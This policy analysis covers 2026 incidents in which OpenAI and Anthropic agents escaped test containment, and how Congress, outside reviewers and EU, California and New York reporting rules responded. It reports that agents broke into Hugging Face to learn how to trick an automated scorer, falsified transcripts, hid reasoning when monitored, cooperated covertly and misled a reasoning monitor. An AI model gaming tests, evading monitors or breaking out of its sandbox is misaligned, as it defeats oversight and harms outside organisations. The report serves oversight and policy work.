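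OpenAI's plan depends heavily on reading what a model writes as it reasons. Blumenthal pointed out that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "less monitorable" when it launched the model on 3 September, and reported signs that Astra hid its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored. He asked why the company had released Astra only weeks after the breach. OpenAI could reply that it now has more safeguards around Astra, but its best evidence for the new monitoring comes from older models whose reasoning was easier to read.

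Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and later resumed them with stricter requirements for outside testers. It moved 150 product engineers, mainly to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Nolan (2026) reports that the company also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that its new live monitors reliably catch and block the kind of behaviour seen in the incidents. It also reported that another new monitor, which reviews the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. This admission is useful because a company that only wanted to reassure Congress could have reported just the first result.

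### How much could the outside reviewers see?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment for the review. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back to fill gaps in the data. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

OpenAI first said, in July, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. Wijk and colleagues corrected this, concluding that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many agents already had answers that would have passed, but they kept going because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers.

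The review still had narrow limits:

- *Dates.* It covered 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the last week. It left out the activity in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- *Questions.* OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven. They did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its remedies would help.
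- *Access.* The reviewers could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- *Publication.* OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. The reviewers said that, apart from what they noted in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule this out. The agents had also falsified small parts of some transcripts, so even complete logs would need careful checking.

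Casar complained that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators" supervised access. Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The official review period was longer, but Blumenthal's concern is fair because the reviewers mostly examined one week and could not investigate what happened outside the agreed dates.

OpenAI's reviewers had been unable to tell the public whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern. Other researchers, who had no access to the company's records, found evidence that it was. Within two weeks, they had found the nearly 20,000 messages from OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German website. They suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June and had tried to cut off access. The Next Web reports that researchers then identified at least ten more sites.

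METR's agreement with Anthropic looks better. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It initially lasts eight weeks, but Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it needs. In August, before the review was finished, Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR when it found a set that its first search had missed, and these led it to the January incident.

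### What followed in Congress

Blumenthal wanted answers to his seven questions by 24 September. Several concerned facts that only OpenAI had, such as whether it had rejected advice from its board's safety committee. He also asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. He quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that such incidents had "been happening for a while".

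It is not clear what, if anything, OpenAI sent Blumenthal or Hawley by their deadlines. Hawley held his hearing a day before the company's answers to him were due, so the senators had little chance to question anyone about a written reply. A hearing two weeks later might have been more useful, even without Altman, if they had a reply by then, because outside experts could have told the senators what the reply left out.

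Other members wanted more direct access to information. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies what they need to judge the models' risks. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with a researcher who had investigated the incident. The briefing can help senators ask better questions, but it doesn't put the answers on the public record.

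The breaches helped prompt a more lasting response in the House. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, even though the White House has opposed regulating AI. Whitesides had also signed the August letter to OpenAI.

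The caucus plans to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers when an AI security incident happens. It also plans to promote bipartisan legislation and wants to help members who don't sit on the relevant committees. But a caucus can't issue subpoenas, so members who notice an incomplete answer would still need a committee to demand the rest.

### Which questions produced new facts?

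The letters were only part of the reason the companies disclosed what they did. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner of Georgetown University was already calling for far more detail three days after OpenAI's first announcement. On 28 July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, and OpenAI added seven points to its own account and promised more "in the coming weeks", according to Fortune (2026). Casar and Matsui wrote almost two weeks later, so OpenAI would probably have published much of its timeline without the letters.

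Questions about dates still got useful answers, whoever asked them. A company can't easily answer such a question with a general statement, and others can check the date it gives. Hugging Face had its own record of the attack, which OpenAI's timeline had to match. Once OpenAI listed its alerts of 27 June and 5 July, readers could see that it had restarted its tests after finding a serious break-in.

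In July, Anthropic said its models had thought they were in a simulation, and argued that the incidents were therefore closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The members' most productive question to the company was whether it had checked that the models really thought so, for example by rerunning the tests.

Anthropic described such experiments in its August reply and published results on 9 September. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models' reasoning had been biased and their actions reckless, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' own explanations. It might have run these experiments anyway, but the question was about a specific weakness in its evidence, which a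 general assurance could not have fixed.

The request for a yearly count produced no figures, although it may be the most important question. "Outside its authorised boundary" could mean a break-in at another company or a failed attempt to open a forbidden file, so a company could give almost any number. But companies can search their records for incidents. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs, and after the January discovery it scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further incidents as severe as the four it had disclosed. Officials could ask every developer how many records it searched, from which dates, by what method, and how many incidents of a defined severity it found.

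Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts in August, the same month it replied to Casar, so a committee could also ask whether the company knew about the fourth incident when it replied.

The demand for a guarantee was the least useful, because no company could honestly agree to it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments. Anthropic's results support this. In a recreated test with a similar fault, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30 percent of the time. At that rate, ten independent runs would have about a 97 percent chance of producing at least one harmful action.

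Anthropic warns that the recreation was a simulation, so the newer models might behave differently on the real internet. Even so, those percentages are more useful to a legislator than a promise. An official who wants to know whether a breach could happen again should ask how often the newest model repeats the behaviour in such a test, and how many of those attempts the company's monitoring stops in time.

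## When must a developer answer, and whom must it tell about a breach?

No general federal law requires American developers to tell the government when someone steals their model weights. California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, and New York will do the same from January 2027. European rules are stricter, because companies that signed the EU's code of practice have promised to report such a theft within five days. Companies share most information with the federal government voluntarily, although officials have started to threaten those that withhold it.

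In April 2026, Senators Grassley and Banks asked nine companies for their notification policies. Their letter, published by Banks's office, describes a wider duty than any of these laws, covering suspected thefts and failed attempts as well as confirmed thefts. A company may need weeks to confirm a theft, so a policy based on suspicion gives much earlier notice than one based on proof.

### Europe's code of practice

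The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add others. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

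The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A theft that hasn't hurt anyone yet isn't on the list. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, closes most of this gap and gives companies fixed deadlines for a first report:

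- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, a theft of weights or a model copying out its own weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for the other harms.

The company then has to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these deadlines, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it could argue that a theft of weights isn't reportable until it causes harm.

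Under the code, each company must also state which attackers its security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The recommended measures resemble RAND's SL3 and include encryption, background checks, outside security reviews and a register of every device that holds model weights. The AI Office could reasonably ask Anthropic how its exclusion of insiders with lasting access fits with the code.

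The AI Office can insist on a reply, and the EU can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading one. Casar could only publish a list of what OpenAI had left out of its answer. The EU's rules apply only to models a company puts on the European market, which is their main limit. If a developer keeps its strongest model for its own staff, it may be able to argue that the duties don't cover a theft of that model.

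### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Both put extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The fourth doesn't require an injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards, but the statute covers only deception that materially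 increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach to California. Nobody was injured. The agents got around OpenAI's controls during a hacking evaluation, but lawyers could dispute whether that evaluation was designed to provoke deception.

New York's definition also counts theft and loss of control only if they cause death or bodily injury, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

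| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations |
| Does theft of weights count by itself? | Yes, for companies that signed the code | No, only if it results in death or injury | No, only if it results in death or injury |
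| Who receives the report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
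| In force in December 2026? | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | No, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the figures for New York's fines and notes that an Illinois law will start in 2027. The state fines are small for these companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum to count as large.

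Officials may learn more from SB 53's other requirements. Brookings explains that large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. California can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley. The public can't demand to see incident reports in either state, although California may pass them to the federal government.

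### A theft discovered on a Monday

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, 4 January 2027, a large developer in California that has signed the EU's code finds that someone has copied the weights of a model it sells in Europe and the United States. Suppose also that every deadline in the table runs from the moment of discovery.

| Report to | If nobody has been hurt | If the theft has already led to an injury |
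|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Saturday, 9 January | Saturday, 9 January |
| New York | No duty | Thursday, 7 January, 9 a.m. |
| California | No duty | Tuesday, 19 January, or Tuesday, 5 January, 9 a.m. if lives are in imminent danger |
| US government | No general duty | No general duty |

If nobody has been hurt, which is the more likely case, an American company would have to tell EU officials but not the US federal government. California's 24-hour rule doesn't help much, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. On a plain reading, a theft that puts lives in imminent danger but hasn't injured anyone doesn't count.

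A worse flaw in the injury condition is that the developer can't see what thieves do with a stolen model. If they use it to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the hospital probably won't know which model they used, and the developer may never learn that it should have filed a report.

Other laws could apply, depending on the company and on what else the thief took:

- *Stock market rules.* The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule in 2023 that gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they decide it is material. If the company decided that on the same Monday, it would have to disclose the theft by Friday.
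- *Privacy laws.* All US states require companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen, and European law gives companies 72 hours to tell a data protection authority. Model weights don't usually count as personal data, but a thief may also take customers' conversations.
- *Defence contracts.* Contractors that hold sensitive Defense Department information generally have 72 hours to report an incident that affects it.

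A 2022 law will also require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once the agency's rules take effect. Those rules will probably cover at least some AI developers, since the government counts information technology as critical infrastructure.

All of these deadlines start when the company discovers the incident or reaches a conclusion about it, so a company can avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them. A 72-hour deadline would not have shortened the months it took Anthropic to notice that its models had broken into other organisations. To shorten such delays, a law would also have to require companies to keep records and search them.

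### What Washington asks companies to share

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers that trained models using more than 10^26 operations to report every quarter on how they protected their model weights and what their safety tests had found. The proposal rested on an order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department never finalised it. The rule would have required developers to give officials answers to many of the questions that senators now ask by letter.

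Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, relies on cooperation. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up the following process:

1. The government develops a classified test of how well models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model".
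3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The government and the developer can then choose together which partners get it early.

The 30 days come before even a limited release, so the government could have the model before the companies that will use it for defence. The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. It has no provision for companies to report thefts, but it directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to check software flaws found by AI and coordinate the fixes.

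Companies were already sharing models voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists Google, xAI and Microsoft among the other companies that had submitted models by the time of the order.

On 29 September, executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's current term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised to keep their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. They also agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. The auditors and internal teams report to the directors. Mascellino's account mentions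 no requirement to tell the government about a breach, and the signatories he names do not include Microsoft or Amazon.

The White House task force known as the SI Force may fill that gap. Its leaders told companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. It discussed no new laws or rules at the October meeting.

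Michael has also threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives companies reason to believe him. Cooperation under such a threat is only partly voluntary. A written duty might be easier on companies, since they would know in advance what they had to report and when.

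Companies also disclose incidents voluntarily. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a framework for reporting cases in which its models act against the company's intentions, and disclosed six more such cases. The framework is useful, but OpenAI can change it whenever it likes.

### Protection for companies that share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of an attack with the government or with each other. If a company follows the law's procedures, nobody can sue it for the sharing itself. The information is exempt from public-records requests, and competitors can exchange it without breaking antitrust law. The company must first remove personal information that isn't relevant to the threat.

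Congress has let these protections become unreliable. They lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived them in November until the end of January 2026, then extended them to 30 September 2026. A company that wants to rely on them after that date has to check whether Congress has renewed them again. During a lapse, its lawyers may want to review information that its security staff would otherwise send immediately.

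The law also covers some AI incidents more clearly than others. It clearly covers malware and the internet addresses that attackers use. It may also cover a jailbreak, as a way of defeating a security control. It is less clear that it covers a company's report that its own model ignored instructions during a test with no outside attacker. The law protects a company for sharing details of a break-in, but the company can still be sued for the security failure that allowed it.

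### Bills that would change the rules

In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the 269-page draft would establish CAISI in law, give it $100 million a year to write voluntary standards, and block state laws on AI model development for three years. If that ban covered incident reporting, it would remove the only US reporting duties written specifically for frontier models, so the draft would need a federal duty to replace them.

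Consumer groups and AI safety organisations want Congress to leave the stronger state laws in place. In a letter dated 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies urged senators to set binding safety standards and require independent audits (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary disclosure lets companies decide how much to reveal. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles for a federal law that would give government testing a larger role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

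The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then expires, and its supporters have to start again.

### Congress asks the government for its standard

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led members of Congress to question the government as closely as they had questioned companies. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent the Commerce Department twelve questions, published as the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members understood that the department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company directly that it needs an export licence, without a public rule. They asked what facts supported the department's finding that the models could help a foreign military intelligence service.

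The members' best question was whether other models had the same ability, including open-weight models that anyone could still download, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. Anthropic has raised the same objection. The members also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order.

They wanted a reply by 26 June. Five Democratic senators were still asking about the department's standards on 3 August, which suggests that it had not given a full public answer. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), contains nine requests. The senators asked how officials distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw the company can fix, and an ability that makes the model too dangerous to release. They also asked how a company can appeal, whether outside experts can take part in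 the testing, and how the government records the model changes it demands informally. Such records matter because a company threatened with export controls may agree to a change that the public never hears about.

Later that month the White House announced its framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government has a fair reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. It has much less reason to hide who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a company can challenge it, because publishing those details wouldn't reveal the questions.

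CAISI may also be publishing less. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd (2026)). In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained that CAISI no longer published some of its results on Chinese models (Khanna (2026)). CAISI did still publish its results on Kimi K3's hacking ability in July. But without regular results, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats similar models alike.

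In October, Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds asked the administration to speed up work on safety and security standards and to give CAISI, which the government has since renamed, enough money and expertise to do it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they also wanted the national laboratories to be able to test models independently, with help from qualified private testers.

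### Should reporting be compulsory?

Supporters of voluntary sharing argue that companies talk more freely when a report can't lead to a fine. An engineer who notices something odd can call a contact in government that afternoon, whereas a compulsory report goes through lawyers, who have reason to wait until the deadline and write as little as possible. Companies also worry that a report will become evidence in a lawsuit, which is why business groups have pressed Congress to keep the 2015 law's protections. A duty that covers too much could also overwhelm a small office with trivial reports.

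Voluntary sharing fails in the cases that matter most, because a company has the strongest reason to stay silent when a theft is embarrassing, when its own carelessness caused the theft, or when it is about to sell shares. Officials can't tell whether a silent company has had no incidents or has chosen not to mention them. Casar and Matsui asked OpenAI and Anthropic for a yearly count of incidents, and neither company gave them one.

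Aviation uses both methods. US airlines must report accidents, while pilots and other staff can report mistakes and near misses in confidence to a programme run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise someone for an unintentional violation that they reported promptly. The law could likewise require AI companies to report any confirmed or probable theft of weights and any break-in by their own models, and protect them when they report failed attempts. That protection should cover the report but not the carelessness behind the incident. Otherwise, a company could escape a lawsuit by reporting the incident.

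The deadline for reporting a breach should depend on what officials can still do about it. Copying out a one-terabyte model takes more than nine days over a connection capped at 10 megabits per second. Investigators called on the first day may be able to help stop or trace the theft, but after 15 days the whole file is gone. The first report can be very short, covering which model is affected, when the company noticed, whether the attack is still going on, and whom to call. Details can follow, as they do under the EU's code.

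A fast channel should also work in both directions. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published a letter in November warning that banks had found AI agents in customers' accounts and sometimes couldn't tell whether the customer had sent them. A bank in that position needs to find out quickly which developer's model is involved, and the developer needs to know that the bank's request is genuine. The government could keep a list of verified contacts who answer at any hour. It could also forward each company's report to every agency that needs it, so that a company dealing with a theft doesn't first have to work out which of four offices to call.
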